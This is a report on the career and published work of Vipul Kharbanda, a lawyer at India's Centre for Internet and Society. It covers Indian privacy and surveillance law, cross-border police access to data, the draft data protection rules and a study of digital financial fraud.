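# Vipul Kharbanda: legal research at India's Centre for Internet and Society

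## Career and role at the Centre for Internet and Society

Vipul Kharbanda is an Indian lawyer who has written on privacy, surveillance and technology law for the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a non-profit research organisation in Bengaluru and New Delhi. The writing found so far dates from 2014 to 2025 and covers state surveillance, cybercrime treaties, cryptocurrency, digital finance and online advertising. When Kharbanda began publishing, India had no general law on personal data, and its courts had not settled whether the Constitution protects privacy. By early 2025, the Supreme Court had ruled that it does, Parliament had passed a data protection statute, and Kharbanda and four others had written CIS's comments on the draft rules for implementing it.

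Kharbanda has left few biographical traces. What there is comes from two emails, a one-page form, some staff pages and the bylines themselves.

### What CIS does and how it publishes

Krishna's *CIS Team*, the staff page of the Centre for Internet and Society as of June 2024, describes the organisation's research as "driven by concerns of human rights and public interest". The staff at that date worked on copyright, telecoms, competition law, artificial intelligence, privacy and the conditions of people who work through apps. A separate team supported Wikipedia and its sister projects in Indian languages. The organisation dates back to 2008, when it set out its aims in a concept note (Centre for Internet and Society, 2008). The note begins with an estimate that 13.9 per cent of the world's population had regular internet access, then discusses the problems of internet policy and opportunities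 to change it. Pranesh Prakash, a co-founder, was policy director until 2018, according to his *About me* page.

CIS publishes its work on its blog. Some posts are complete essays, while others briefly introduce a longer paper and link to it. Kharbanda's *An Analysis of the RBI's Draft Framework on Regulatory Sandbox for Fintech* (2019) is one of these longer papers. It discusses a proposal by the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, for trials of new financial technology. CIS also publishes long reports based on surveys and interviews, and practical guides, including a manual for lawyers on internet shutdowns, online surveillance and the seizure of devices.

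CIS researchers also write submissions to government, responding to drafts that ministries, regulators and official committees publish for comment. They post the text of these responses online. One example on the Centre for Internet and Society's *Internet Governance Main* page is a June 2024 response by three researchers to a draft law on competition in digital markets.

Bylines are the main evidence for Kharbanda's work. The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) published a post about American access to data with a notice that the views were those of the individual authors, so an essay Kharbanda signed alone is decent evidence of Kharbanda's own views. CIS makes submissions in its own name and credits the researchers underneath, so a submission with five names on it is evidence of what CIS was prepared to tell the government.

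The order of the authors' names does not show who did what. The 2024 response lists its three authors alphabetically by first name, and the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) says so next to the names. On the CIS blog, a 2025 report on digital finance also lists its six authors by first name, which puts Vipul Kharbanda last. The 2025 comments on the data protection rules list their five authors by surname, which puts Kharbanda second.

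### Privacy in Indian law before and after 2017

India's Constitution does not mention privacy. In *M.P. Sharma v. Satish Chandra* (1954), a case about search and seizure, eight judges of the Supreme Court declined to read a right to privacy into it. In *Kharak Singh v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1962), a case about police surveillance of a man at home, the majority of a six-judge bench said explicitly that the Constitution guaranteed no such right. The court still struck down the night visits to his house, but on other grounds.

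Smaller benches then recognised some protection for privacy despite these rulings. In *Gobind v. State of Madhya Pradesh* (1975), three judges tentatively assumed that a limited right existed. In *PUCL v. Union of India* (1997), two judges held that telephone tapping intrudes on privacy and that the state must follow a lawful procedure to do it. Lawyers relied on this tentative right, but a small bench of the Supreme Court cannot overrule a larger one. In 2015, government lawyers used this point to defend Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme. They argued that Indians had no fundamental right to privacy because the benches of 1954 and 1962 had said so and no bench of equal size had disagreed.

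The court convened nine judges to settle the question. On 24 August 2017, in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, all nine held that privacy is a fundamental right. They located it in Article 21 of the Constitution, which protects life and personal liberty, and in the other freedoms guaranteed by the same part of the Constitution. They overruled the two older decisions to the extent that those had denied the right. In Justice D.Y. Chandrachud's opinion for four of the judges, the state may intrude on privacy if a law allows it, the aim is legitimate, and the means are proportionate to that aim.

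The 2017 ruling left open how strictly courts should apply such a test. Chowdhury (2019), in *Privacy and Citizenship in India*, argued for a rigorous standard of review based on human dignity and democracy. The ruling also did not create a data protection statute. In January 2019, *State of Privacy India*, produced by the London-based campaign group Privacy International and CIS, listed the judgment first among its key facts, followed by the facts that India had no data protection act and no data protection agency.

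Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) in 2023. Section 17 gives the government broad exemptions from much of what the Act requires of others, and lets it process personal data without consent for reasons of national security and public order. The state is still bound by the right to privacy, but *India's surveillance landscape after the DPDPA*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objects that no oversight mechanism exists to hold state agencies to account if they misuse the exemptions.

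Kharbanda's first pieces predate the 2017 judgment. A lawyer who criticised a surveillance power in 2014 or 2015 could cite *PUCL*, but the argument that *PUCL* had no legal basis was still unanswered.

### Training and first years at CIS

The best source for Kharbanda's early career is *Introduction to the mailing list* (Kharbanda, 2015), an email sent on 31 August 2015 to a group discussing human rights at ICANN. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses. Kharbanda wrote of being "a lawyer by qualification" who had graduated from law school in 2007, had worked for about two years in a corporate law firm in India, and was now a consultant with CIS. Kharbanda also mentioned a background mostly in Indian privacy law.

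That leaves a gap between about 2009, two years after 2007, and 27 October 2014, the date of the earliest byline found, on a case comment about surveillance. Kharbanda may have spent those years on privacy law, at CIS or elsewhere, or on something else. The remark about a background in privacy does not show which, since by August 2015 it could have described the work for CIS. CIS published Kharbanda's "Policy Paper on Surveillance in India" that same month, and CIS's *The surveillance industry and human rights* cited it in footnotes several years later.

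Kharbanda did not name the law school or the firm, and a non-exhaustive search did not identify either. The search also found no author biography, no date for when Kharbanda joined CIS, and no record of enrolment with a state bar council, which an Indian lawyer needs to practise in court. The only job title it found was "consultant".

### The ICANN statement

A short statement-of-interest form, *Vipul Kharbanda SOI*, also connects Kharbanda with ICANN. It lists CIS as the organisation represented, a background in privacy law, and interests in the right to privacy and freedom of expression. The form does not give a date or name the group that was to receive it, but both can be inferred with fair confidence.

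The form mentions Kharbanda's membership of the human rights mailing list. In the email of 31 August 2015 Kharbanda was "probably the newest entrant" on that list, so the form is unlikely to be much older than the email. On 9 September, Kharbanda (2015), in *CCWP*, told the list that Prakash had joined a sub-group on human rights and that Kharbanda was in the process of joining it too. The sub-group was drafting a human rights commitment for ICANN's bylaws. It belonged to the CCWG-Accountability, a working group drawn from across the ICANN community, which was rewriting the rules for holding ICANN to account as the United States government prepared to give up its oversight of the organisation.

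Everyone who took part in the CCWG-Accountability had to file a statement of interest. ICANN's *Members & Participants* page requires it to include at least the person's name, organisation, areas of interest, relationships with other affected parties, and country of residence. The five headings on Kharbanda's form match that list almost item for item. Kharbanda most likely filed it for the CCWG-Accountability in or around September 2015.

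Probably little came of it. *Human Rights in CCWG on accountability* (Perrin, 2015) quotes advice from Avri Doria, another member of the mailing list, that anyone concerned with the wording of the bylaw should take part in the working group's Work Party 4. The timetable in ICANN's *WP4 Meetings* shows that the sub-group planned to finish the wording in the week of 7 September and have it approved the week after. Kharbanda's message came in the middle of that first week. The working group's list of participants includes Prakash but not Kharbanda, although several of its entries are blank. A successor group on human rights met from August 2016, and ICANN's *Human Rights* page lists Prakash among its active participants but does not list Kharbanda as a participant or observer.

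The September message is also slight evidence that Kharbanda, a consultant, did more for CIS than write occasional commissioned articles. The people on the mailing list were preparing a chart that matched ICANN's policies with human rights and a paper on how international standards of corporate social responsibility might apply to ICANN. Kharbanda told these outsiders that "we at CIS" would most like to contribute to the paper. He also called the policy director a colleague.

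### Later bylines and co-authors

Kharbanda's subjects widened from 2018. The Centre for Internet and Society's author page for Kharbanda, *Latest content created by this user*, has ten entries dated between November 2018 and March 2020, three of them duplicates. Of the other seven, four are about cybercrime treaties and access to evidence across borders, two are about cryptocurrency, and one is about the Reserve Bank's plan for financial technology. The page omits everything from 2025, so it is probably an old copy and isn't evidence that Kharbanda stopped writing in 2020.

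Kharbanda co-wrote some of the work from these years. *An Analysis of the CLOUD Act and Implications for India*, by Hickok and Kharbanda, examined a 2018 American law on access to data held by American companies. By 2025 Kharbanda usually wrote with others, and of the three publications that spring, only the one on advertising technology was Kharbanda's alone.

Kharbanda wrote the comments on the draft data protection rules with four colleagues. Their jobs, which Krishna describes as of June 2024, may explain why CIS put them together. Pallavi Bedi, a senior researcher and lawyer, worked on privacy and data protection. Shweta Mohandas, a policy officer, covered privacy, artificial intelligence and intellectual property. Anubha Sinha, also a lawyer, studied how copyright affects access to knowledge and followed negotiations at the World Trade Organization and the World Intellectual Property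 Organization. Isha Suri, a research lead with degrees in law and electrical engineering, worked on telecoms and competition.

Kharbanda wrote the report on digital finance with Amrita Sengupta, Chiara Furtado, Garima Agrawal, Nishkala Sekhar and Puthiya Purayil Sneha. Sengupta, a research and programme lead, trained in sociology and internet studies and worked on gender and technology, digital access and research ethics. Krishna's descriptions don't mention a law degree for any of these five, so Kharbanda seems to have been the lawyer on the team.

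### Current position

The staff page of June 2024 lists all nine of these co-authors but not Kharbanda. The page is thorough, including staff from the executive director to the office assistant as well as two non-resident fellows, so an accidental omission is possible but unlikely.

The other staff pages add little. Rao's *Fellows* does not list Kharbanda either, but it dates from November 2021. An undated page from the Centre for Internet and Society profiles only four people, three of them programme officers. They can hardly have been the whole staff, so Kharbanda's absence from that page does not show that Kharbanda never held a staff post.

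The simplest explanation is that Kharbanda continued to work for CIS as an outside consultant, as in 2015. This would fit the only known job title and explain why Kharbanda is missing from the staff page in 2024 but wrote for CIS in 2025. Kharbanda could also have joined the staff after June 2024. The byline does not show which is correct, because CIS also credits other people whom the 2024 page omits. Upasana Hembram wrote on open-source software in government apps in March 2025, and Chakshu Sang co-wrote a report on mental health apps in January 2025.

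Kharbanda's last known publication for CIS is the report on advertising technology of 24 April 2025, which is also the newest item on the CIS *Internet Governance Blog*. The latest available listing of the main CIS blog has no posts by anyone after 31 May 2025, only five weeks later, so the lack of newer work by Kharbanda is weak evidence that Kharbanda has left.

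## Writing on surveillance and police access to data, from 2014

### The Soni case

*The Gujarat High Court Judgment on the Snoopgate Issue* (Kharbanda, 2014) is a short case comment on *Pranlal N. Soni v. State of Gujarat*, a ruling on an official inquiry into alleged spying. Indian media reported in 2013 that the Gujarat government had kept a woman under surveillance in 2009. According to those reports, Amit Shah supervised the operation at the behest of Narendra Modi, who was then the state's chief minister and had become prime minister by the time of the ruling.

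The woman and her father told several public bodies, including the Supreme Court, that the surveillance had not interfered with their privacy, and their petition indicated that the father had asked for it as a security measure. The Gujarat government still appointed a two-member commission of inquiry. The woman and her father asked the High Court to quash the appointment, arguing that it violated their right to life and liberty. They said that constant media attention had made them move house four times in a few months, that their email accounts had been hacked, and that they had received scores of indecent calls.

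The court quashed the inquiry. Kharbanda mentions that the petitioners also argued technical points, but he does not describe them, and his comment deals mainly with the court's brief remarks on privacy. To bring the case, the woman had to show a breach of a fundamental right, and Kharbanda thought privacy was the most obvious one. The court did not examine whether the surveillance had invaded her privacy, but accepted her statement that only the media attention had.

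Kharbanda wrote that the ruling could be read to mean that if a person under surveillance does not feel their privacy has been invaded, a court will take their word for it without examining the facts. But Kharbanda warned against this reading because the court had spent little time on the question and its analysis was too thin to affect privacy law.

The warning was sound, because under such a rule a government could avoid scrutiny by getting the target to say the surveillance was welcome, and someone the police have been watching may have reasons to say so. Other lawyers judged the episode without relying on the woman's statement. Arun's *Paper-Thin Safeguards and Mass Surveillance in India* called the surveillance illegal and its purposes "obviously illegitimate", and cited it as proof that India needed better safeguards.

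### How an interception order worked

Kharbanda's "Policy Paper on Surveillance in India" sets out the grounds on which Indian law lets the state listen to someone's calls, which do not include a father's request. The Centre for Internet and Society's *August 2015 Bulletin* (2015) credits the paper to Kharbanda alone and dates it 3 August 2015. CIS also published *State of Cyber Security and Surveillance in India*, which reviews much the same law, but neither that paper nor *GSMA Research Outputs*, the collection where Hickok (2015) posted it, names an author.

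The policy paper on the Centre for Internet and Society website describes how telephone tapping worked under section 5 of the Telegraph Act. The government could order it only during a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. The Supreme Court read both conditions narrowly. An emergency meant a sudden state of affairs that affected the public at large and called for immediate action, and either condition had to be "apparent to a reasonable person", so officials could not rely on a secret emergency or danger. The government also had to find the tapping necessary or expedient for one of five purposes: India's sovereignty and integrity, the security of the state, friendly relations with other countries, public order, or preventing incitement to an offence. A threat to national security did not justify tapping unless there was also an emergency or a danger to the public.

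From 2007, Rule 419A of the Telegraph Rules gave the decision to the home secretary, the top civil servant in the central or state home department. In unavoidable circumstances, an authorised official of joint secretary rank could decide instead. The order had to give reasons and name the official who would receive the messages. It was lawful only if the government could not reasonably get the information another way. It lasted 60 days and could be renewed up to a total of 180 days.

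The rule also let agencies start tapping without an order when they could not feasibly get one first, either because the area was remote or for "operational reasons". The head or deputy head of a central agency could approve the tapping, as could a state police officer of at least inspector general rank. They had to tell the home secretary within three working days, and had to stop if no confirmation came within seven. "Operational reasons" is a loose phrase, and agencies could use it to tap for up to a week without outside approval.

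A police officer then delivered the order to the telephone company, which had two hours to acknowledge it. Every fifteen days the company sent the agencies a list of the orders it had received, so that they could spot forgeries. A copy of each order also went to a review committee within seven working days. The central government's committee consisted of the cabinet secretary and the secretaries for legal affairs and telecommunications. It could cancel an order and have copies of the intercepted messages destroyed. It met at least once every two months, so a 60-day order could expire before the committee had looked at it.

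Section 69 of the IT Act lets the government order the interception, monitoring and decryption of data on computers. The 2009 rules under that section largely copy the telephone procedure, with the same officials giving the orders and the same limits of 60 and 180 days. Hickok and Kharbanda noted that the same review committee oversees both Acts. But the grounds in the IT Act are broader. It does not require a public emergency or a danger to public safety, and it permits interception to investigate any offence. Anyone who refuses to help with an order can go to prison for seven years, a penalty that Hickok and Kharbanda called disproportionate.

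Police could avoid both procedures if they wanted messages that a company had already stored. Section 91 of the Code of Criminal Procedure let the officer in charge of a police station order a company to hand over information for an investigation, whereas collecting a suspect's future emails required the home secretary's approval. According to Hickok and Kharbanda, police routinely used Section 91 for electronic data. No committee reviewed these orders, and no rule limited how much data police could take or how long they could keep it.

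### The case for a single law

In the policy paper, Kharbanda proposed "a single legislation which deals with all aspects of surveillance and interception", including officers watching people in the street. The Constitution puts the police under the states, and each state has its own police act and manual, so Kharbanda used the central government's Model Police Manual as a guide to what these contain.

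The manual lists "surveillance and checking of bad characters" among police duties. Constables are to keep track of people with a "history sheet", which the manual does not define but people generally take to mean a criminal record. When officers come across a "suspicious stranger", they write to the police station for the area where the stranger claims to have lived. The manual does not explain what makes a stranger suspicious. Kharbanda cited historical research on the use of similarly vague terms under British rule, when a dark complexion, a broad chin or a scanty beard could mark someone as a bad character without any conviction.

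Telecom licences add further rules. An early type of mobile licence required the company to install, at its own expense, equipment that could monitor at least 210 calls at once. For each monitored call, the company also had to supply the target's location and a record of failed call attempts. The company owed these duties under its contract with the government, while the Telegraph Rules set the limits on tapping.

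The strongest evidence for Kharbanda's proposal is the difference in legal protection between live and stored messages. An email loses nearly all its protection once it has arrived, which is hard to justify, and a single law could apply the stricter procedure to both. That law could also settle whether the state needs a public emergency before it reads someone's messages, which should not depend on which statute an official cites.

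The constitutional obstacle can probably be overcome. Parliament cannot rewrite the states' police manuals, but it shares power with the states over criminal procedure and could use that power to regulate how police collect evidence, even if the law did not cover some routine street surveillance.

A more serious objection is that uniform rules can still be weak. If Parliament merged the existing laws and kept their common features, civil servants would still approve interceptions and other civil servants would still review them. Hickok and Kharbanda wrote in 2018 that the review committee gave "a semblance of oversight" but consisted entirely of members of the executive. Merging the laws would also not fix two other problems they raised: India's intelligence agencies do not answer to Parliament or the national auditor, and there had been reports of surveillance outside the legal procedure.

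Other CIS work suggests the same. One presentation compared Indian law with the Necessary and Proportionate principles, surveillance standards drawn up by civil society groups. According to CIS's summary, it found no comprehensive provisions on judicial authorisation, proportionality or transparency, so merging the existing laws would not supply these safeguards. A separate CIS brief argues that piecemeal oversight could work better than a comprehensive system, depending on how a country implements it.

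Some of the largest surveillance systems were also set up outside the interception statutes. *The Development of Surveillance Technology in India* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes invasive systems that the executive created by order, with no provision for judicial review. A law on who may sign an interception order would not cover these systems unless Parliament included them.

The single law is therefore worth having only if it also creates an independent reviewer. A group of privacy activists drafted such a bill, with independent commissions and oversight by both courts and legislators, but LSE (2019) reported that a lack of political will had stalled it. Requiring a judge's approval would also add to the courts' work. Hickok and Kharbanda acknowledged that Indian courts were already overburdened, with about 33 million cases pending in 2018, and that this made approval by officials less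 controversial. An overworked judge might approve most requests with little thought, but would still be independent of the government requesting the information.

### The Telecommunications Act, 2023

Parliament replaced the Telegraph Act with the Telecommunications Act, 2023, and the new interception power in section 20 took effect in June 2024. Parliament could have used the new Act to merge the laws but did not. The government can still order interception only in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety, and for almost the same purposes as under the old Act. The new Act adds disaster management as an example of a public emergency and lets the government demand messages in an "intelligible format", which could mean decryption.

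New interception rules replaced Rule 419A in December 2024. They kept the home secretary as the usual authority, the limits of 60 and 180 days, and a review committee of senior officials, but added a protection for the person under surveillance. If the home secretary does not confirm an emergency interception within seven working days, the agency must stop, as under the old rule. The new rules also bar it from using what it has collected for any purpose, including as evidence in court. This matters because, as Hickok and Kharbanda pointed out, Indian courts do not follow the American doctrine that excludes evidence derived from an illegal search.

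The IT Act still applies alongside the 2023 Act, because Parliament left section 69 and the 2009 rules in place. The overlap may have grown, since the 2023 Act defines a message to include text, video and data streams. An agency that wants someone's internet traffic could plausibly use either statute, and the IT Act does not require an emergency. Section 94 of the new criminal procedure code, which replaced the old code in July 2024, keeps the power over stored data from the old section 91 and expressly mentions electronic communications. Kharbanda's 2015 complaint about scattered laws with different standards still applies to the newer statutes.

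### DNA profiling

CIS sent the government comments on a draft Human DNA Profiling Bill in the same month as the policy paper. The August 2015 bulletin dates the comments 27 August and credits them to Elonnai Hickok, Kharbanda and Vanya Rakesh. According to a CIS report on a roundtable about surveillance and privacy, Kharbanda opened the meeting and described the organisation's work on the DNA bill, Aadhaar and surveillance law. No later work on DNA profiling under Kharbanda's byline was found.

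### Requests to American companies

Much of the data that Indian police want belongs to customers of American companies. From 2016, Kharbanda and Hickok wrote a series of papers on how police could get it. *Cross Border Cooperation on Criminal Matters* (Hickok and Kharbanda, July 2016) is the earliest found for this report.

American law let companies give foreign police metadata, such as a subscriber's name or location, on request. To get the content of messages, the police had to use a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT), under which one government formally asks another for evidence. An American judge then had to issue a warrant under the American legal standard of "probable cause". The process typically took months, and governments and courts looked for ways around it. In one case that Kharbanda and Hickok describe, a district court in Visakhapatnam forbade Google to obey a Californian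 court's order to hand over the password for an Indian resident's Gmail account.

In 2016 the US Department of Justice proposed letting approved foreign governments send data requests directly to American companies, without an American warrant. The Centre for Internet and Society's *MLATs and the proposed Amendments to the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act*, which Kharbanda and Hickok later cited as their own work of October 2016, examined whether India could qualify. Its objections to the plan included the lack of case law interpreting the new standard for requests and the difficulty companies would have checking whether a request met the terms of an agreement, for example that it did not discriminate by religion.

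They nevertheless concluded that the US attorney general could approve India without much difficulty if both governments wanted it. They assumed that the attorney general would be biased towards approval, because talks would get that far only if both sides had the political will, and they read Indian law just as generously. This is a reasonable way to predict what officials will do, but it does not show that Indian law protects privacy well enough.

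Congress passed a version of the plan in March 2018 as the CLOUD Act. Hickok and Kharbanda had written their analysis of the Act by 18 September, when Hickok gave a talk based on it in Washington (Centre for Internet and Society, *Forecasting the Implications of the CLOUD Act Around the World*, 2018). They were more doubtful this time. The 2016 draft had listed "factors to be considered" in judging a foreign country's laws, but the Act called them "factors to be met", which they took to mean that India had to satisfy every one.

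Their main concern was section 91, which let police order the release of stored data without oversight. They thought this could be a significant hurdle to an agreement. They also saw problems with secrecy, because telecom companies read the confidentiality rules as forbidding them to publish even the total number of interception requests. India's rules on keeping certain data inside the country were hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement for a free flow of information. They judged the interception laws closer to adequate, which seems generous because the Act requires review by a court or "other independent authority", and their own paper doubted the review committee's independence.

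The paper's most important point is that the slow treaty process protects Indians. When Indian police want an email from an American company, an American judge has to find probable cause, and Indian law requires nothing of the kind. An agreement that did not first require India to change its law would let the government read such emails "at a much lower standard". But the prospect of an agreement might persuade India to reform. Hickok and Kharbanda cited an expert view that Britain brought judges into its approval process in 2016 partly to qualify for one. Britain and Australia had each concluded an agreement, but India had not, when Srinivasan and Chhel took up the question in *India's Proposed Data Protection Law and an India-US Executive Agreement*.

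### The Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe drafted with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa, offers another route to evidence abroad. The Centre for Internet and Society's *International Cooperation in Cybercrime* explains how the convention works and why India has stayed out. The post has no byline, but its web address contains Kharbanda's name, and its footnotes cite web pages consulted on 28 March 2019.

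Under the convention, a country that needs data from another member can first ask that member to preserve the data for at least 60 days, so that nobody deletes it while the formal request is under way. Each member keeps a 24-hour contact point. The formal request still goes through central authorities and often a court, and a reply generally takes between six months and two years.

The paper gives one case in which cooperation worked. A Norwegian bank robber on the run used an email account with a British provider. Each time he logged in, British police passed his internet address to police in Spain, who traced it to an internet café in Madrid but always arrived too late. When he moved to Málaga, a smaller city, the Spanish police watched all the cafés in one area and caught him. The paper notes that Britain and Spain would have been unlikely to go to such trouble over a petty crime.

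It lists five apparent reasons for India's refusal to sign:

- India did not help to draft the convention.
- Article 32(b) lets police obtain data stored in another country without that country's permission, if someone with lawful authority over the data consents.
- Members can refuse requests on many grounds.
- The convention does not cover attacks by states, and the countries from which most attacks on India are likely to come have not signed it.
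- India should work for a United Nations treaty instead.

The paper answers the first objection by pointing out that India has signed other treaties it did not help draft. On the second, some Indian officials apparently held almost the opposite view, that Article 32 gives police too few ways to reach data abroad. The third describes a real weakness, but staying outside the convention gives India no firmer promises.

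The paper concludes that a better treaty would need most of the world to join. Until then, it recommends expanding the Budapest Convention, which had 62 members at the time, to give other countries more reason to sign. Unlike the CLOUD Act paper, it treats slow police access to evidence as the main problem and gives privacy much less attention.

The Council of Europe's *Status regarding Budapest Convention* shows no signature or ratification by India. The United Nations has since produced its own cybercrime convention, which removes the fifth reason. According to Mondaq's *United Nations Hanoi Convention Against Cybercrime*, India was closely involved in drafting the UN convention but has reportedly held back from signing it, possibly because it could conflict with India's data protection standards and the 2017 privacy judgment.

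## Work on digital finance, data protection and online advertising, to 2025

### The DPDP Act

Kharbanda's work on surveillance was about the state's access to people's messages, while the three publications of spring 2025 deal mostly with companies. The DPDP Act is the main law on what companies may do with personal data. In *Mapping the Legal and Regulatory Frameworks of the Ad-Tech Ecosystem in India*, Kharbanda (2025) outlines the Act and considers it a significant improvement on the 2011 data rules, though much thinner than earlier drafts.

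The Act calls an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data a "data fiduciary", and the person the data describes a "data principal". A company generally needs the person's consent to use their data. Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be about as easy as giving it. Consent covers only the data the company needs. The Act gives the example of a telemedicine app that asks a patient to let it use her data for treatment and read her phone's contact list. She agrees to both, but her consent counts only for the treatment.

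Section 7 of the Act lists "legitimate uses" of data that do not need consent, including paying state benefits, responding to medical emergencies and some employment purposes. Kharbanda's outline makes consent sound like the only lawful basis for using data.

Companies must take reasonable security precautions, report data breaches, and erase a person's data when the person withdraws consent. They may not track children or aim advertising at them unless the government allows it. The government can designate companies that handle large or sensitive collections of data as "significant data fiduciaries". These companies must appoint a data protection officer based in India and an independent auditor, and must regularly assess the risks of what they do.

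Individuals can ask a company what it is doing with their data and who else has received it. They can have the data corrected or erased, complain, and nominate someone to use these rights if they die or lose capacity. A new Data Protection Board can investigate and fine companies, but the government had not yet set it up when Kharbanda wrote.

Kharbanda notes in one sentence, without criticism, that the central government can name public bodies that are entirely exempt from the Act. This is a little surprising after the surveillance papers, but the subject here was advertising.

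### Objections to the draft rules

The Act leaves much of the detail to rules, which the government published in draft in January 2025. On 6 March, the Centre for Internet and Society responded with comments by Kharbanda and four colleagues.

Their most serious objection was to Rule 22, which let the government demand information from any company holding personal data. They argued this power was too wide to satisfy the 2017 privacy judgment because it lacked safeguards such as necessity and proportionality. The government could also order the company to keep a demand secret, although the section of the Act underlying the rule does not mention secrecy. The five authors cited *State of U.P. v. Raj Narain* (1975), in which the Supreme Court recognised a public right to know what officials do, and asked for a supervisor to check secrecy orders. The draft limited secrecy to cases where disclosure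 could harm India's sovereignty or security, but officials would decide which cases qualified. Kharbanda had criticised interception law for much the same reason.

The draft required a company to tell every affected person about every data breach without delay. The authors proposed that companies report all breaches to the Board but tell individuals only about those likely to put them at high risk, a threshold similar to the one in European law. This would spare people a stream of trivial warnings, but the company that lost the data would be the first to judge how serious the loss was.

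They also noticed that a company had to report what it had done to limit the damage, but could comply by reporting that it had done nothing. This is a good point, though slightly overstated, because the Act lets the Board order a company to limit the damage after a breach, as Kharbanda's own outline notes. The company is still free to do nothing in the hours or days before the Board acts, when a stolen password is most useful to a thief.

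The draft required a parent's verified consent before a company used a child's data. The authors pointed out that a site cannot tell who is a child without checking everyone's age, which could end anonymous use, and that parents might have to hand over more data to prove who they were. They suggested taking children's data out of the Act and writing a separate law on children's digital rights. Unless Parliament passed that law at the same time, children would lose the Act's ban on tracking and targeted advertising.

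Their argument about sending data abroad is weaker. Under the Act, companies can send data to any country the government has not restricted. The authors thought Rule 14 replaced this with a list of permitted countries and so went beyond the Act. But the draft rule let the government set conditions for making data available to foreign states and their agencies, and did not require it to approve a country first.

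The objection to Rule 15, which exempted research from the Act, is more persuasive. The authors warned that a laboratory owned by Google or Meta could claim the exemption for work that only its owner would see, and they suggested conditions such as publishing the results.

The authors also asked for details missing from the draft. It did not explain how a company would know that someone was using a "consent manager", a registered service through which people give and withdraw consent. It also did not specify how thorough the yearly risk assessments of significant data fiduciaries had to be, and the authors feared that these companies would use them for "whitewashing". They wanted these companies to obtain explicit consent, but this would add little because the Act already requires any consent to involve a clear affirmative action.

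The government issued the final rules in November 2025 and left the main points largely unchanged. Companies must still tell people about every breach, however small. The rules also keep the wording on foreign states and the power to keep demands for information secret. They provided for the Data Protection Board immediately, but gave companies 18 months, until May 2027, to meet most of their duties. On that timetable, most of the protections described above are not yet in force in December 2026.

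None of the Kharbanda publications found for this report is about artificial intelligence. CIS's 2025 comments on India's AI governance guidelines are credited to three other authors, so they are not evidence of Kharbanda's views.

### Cryptocurrency and digital finance

Kharbanda had written about financial technology before 2025. Besides the 2019 paper on the Reserve Bank's plan for trials, the Centre for Internet and Society's author page lists two posts of 5 March 2020 on cryptocurrency. One is a short history of its regulation in India. The other is titled "RBI Ban on Cryptocurrencies not backed by any data or statistics", a criticism close to one the Supreme Court had made a day earlier. The court had struck down the Reserve Bank's order that stopped banks from serving cryptocurrency businesses, partly because the Reserve Bank could not show that those businesses had harmed any institution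 it regulated.

*Navigating the Digitalisation of Finance* (Sengupta, Furtado and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, using a survey and interviews to examine the harm people suffer when they bank online, pay by phone or receive welfare payments through digital systems. The six authors claim equal authorship. The summary page by Sengupta and colleagues lists Kharbanda under research design or report writing, but not under data analysis. An earlier project page, *User Experiences of Digital Financial Risks and Harms* (Sengupta, Furtado and colleagues, 2023), does not name Kharbanda, who may have joined after the project began.

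Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supported the work from November 2022 to February 2025. Google runs one of India's largest payment apps, so it had an interest in the subject. According to the report, its views are not necessarily those of its donors, and some of its recommendations would cost payment companies money.

A survey firm interviewed 3,784 people in person between April and September 2024, in eight states and Delhi. It filled quotas for groups the researchers wanted to hear from, including 252 transgender people, 230 people with disabilities and 446 people aged 60 or over. The researchers also interviewed 18 specialists, such as journalists, security experts and staff of community organisations, whom they found partly through referrals. Local organisations helped to arrange seven focus groups with another 63 people.

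The survey covered only people with bank accounts, so it left out those most excluded from finance. The authors acknowledge that, because of the quotas, the percentages describe the people interviewed and not India as a whole.

Many respondents could not use digital finance alone. Sixty per cent of those who banked online had sought help with it, and over half of respondents shared details such as passwords or payment PINs with relatives. Some had little choice but to share them. One visually impaired participant explained that one-time passwords expired before a screen reader could get through the transaction, so people asked others for help and gave them the codes.

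Some welfare recipients collect their money from banking correspondents, local agents who pay out cash after a fingerprint or similar check. A researcher who works with welfare campaigns said that agents routinely charged for this service, which is supposed to be free, and that nobody monitored them. Fewer than a tenth of the 1,012 recipients in the survey used these agents, but the alternative for many villagers is a long trip to a crowded bank branch.

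The survey found that 234 people, or 6.2 per cent, had experienced online fraud. The most common kinds were fake shopping sites, investment platforms and scams involving the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's instant payment system. Losses ranged from 55 to 500,000 rupees. Victims who earned between 5,001 and 10,000 rupees a month had a median loss of 5,000 rupees, at least half a month's income. The median loss was the same for victims who earned over 30,000 rupees a month.

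The overall fraud rate needs some caution because none of the 294 respondents in Karnataka reported fraud, while 6.7 per cent did elsewhere. At that rate, about 20 people in Karnataka would have reported it, and getting none by chance would be extremely unlikely. It is also hard to believe that there was no fraud among them, since Karnataka contains Bengaluru, one of the country's technology centres. The interviewers there probably asked or recorded the question differently. The study leaves Karnataka out of its analysis of fraud.

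Only 91 of the 234 victims reported the fraud to the police, a bank or another authority. Ten of them got all their money back, 59 could not recover it and 12 gave up trying. The focus groups and interviews help explain why so few victims reported it. Police told a woman near Pune that there was no point in complaining because she would never get her money back. Helpline staff described women who feared their husbands would find out. Some scammers threaten to publish intimate images, and gay or transgender victims may pay because going to the police could reveal their identity to their families.

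According to the study, 81 per cent of victims who lost money suffered financial hardship and 82 per cent suffered stress or other emotional harm. Both percentages are based on 91 people, the same number as the victims who reported the fraud, while the figures on losses cover all 234. If the researchers asked only people who had gone to the authorities, the percentages probably overstate the harm to victims in general, since people with heavier losses have more reason to report them.

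The most useful result for the law is that most victims made the payments themselves. About 46 per cent deposited money in the scammer's account, and another 16 per cent paid through a fraudulent link. Reserve Bank guidelines of 2017 protect customers against *unauthorised* transactions, though a customer who negligently reveals payment details can lose that protection. The guidelines do little for someone tricked into making a payment.

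Sengupta and colleagues point to a British rule of October 2024 that requires banks to reimburse victims of this kind of fraud. Such a rule would give banks a reason to stop suspicious payments, which they can do far more easily than a pensioner deceived by a caller posing as a policeman. But banks may also delay honest payments or turn away customers who look risky, possibly the same poor and elderly people the researchers want to help.

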